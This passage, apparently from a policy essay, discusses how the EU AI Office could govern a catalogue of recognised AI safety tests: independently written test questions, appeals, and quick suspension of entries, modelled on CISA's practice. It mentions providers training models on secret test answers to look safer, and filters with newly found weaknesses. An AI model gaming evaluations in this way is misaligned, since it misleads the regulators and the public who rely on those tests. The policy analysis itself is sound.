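Declaring interests would have helped less in this case, because the experts already knew that the method came from the NSA. They needed to know how the points were chosen. A test of AI models can have a similar hidden part. If a provider submits a test with secret questions that it wrote itself, it could train its own model on the answers, making its competitors look more dangerous by comparison. Disclosing that the provider wrote the test would only warn readers of this problem. The Office could remove the provider's advantage by having an independent team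 write the scored questions.

Appeals have to serve both companies that think the Office wrongly refused their method and outside researchers who think a recognised measure doesn't work. EU courts can generally review only acts that have legal effects, so they might refuse to hear a complaint about an entry that is formally just information. A company might then have to wait until the Office fined it before a judge considered the question. The Office should therefore offer its own appeal. Members of the Scientific Panel who hadn't worked on the entry could give a public opinion, and the Office would have to give written reasons for departing from it. Researchers should have the same right of appeal as companies, since a provider that benefits from an easy test is unlikely to complain about it.

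CISA has a useful rule for withdrawing entries from its catalogue quickly. It removes an entry only if the manufacturer's fix causes a worse problem than the flaw, and restores it once the manufacturer has solved that problem. In May 2022 it removed a Windows flaw within days because Microsoft's update could prevent some servers from checking users' identities. It restored the entry in July with instructions for installing the update safely.

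The AI Office could likewise suspend an entry first and investigate afterwards. Competitors might abuse this by raising doubts about each other's methods, so the Office should ask for evidence that another team can check, such as a working attack. It should also tell providers how to respond to a suspension. They should stop relying on a test that no longer works, but they should usually keep a filter with a newly discovered weakness running while they add another safeguard, because a filter that stops most attacks is better than none. The Office would know whom to warn first if providers had already told it which recognised measures they use.
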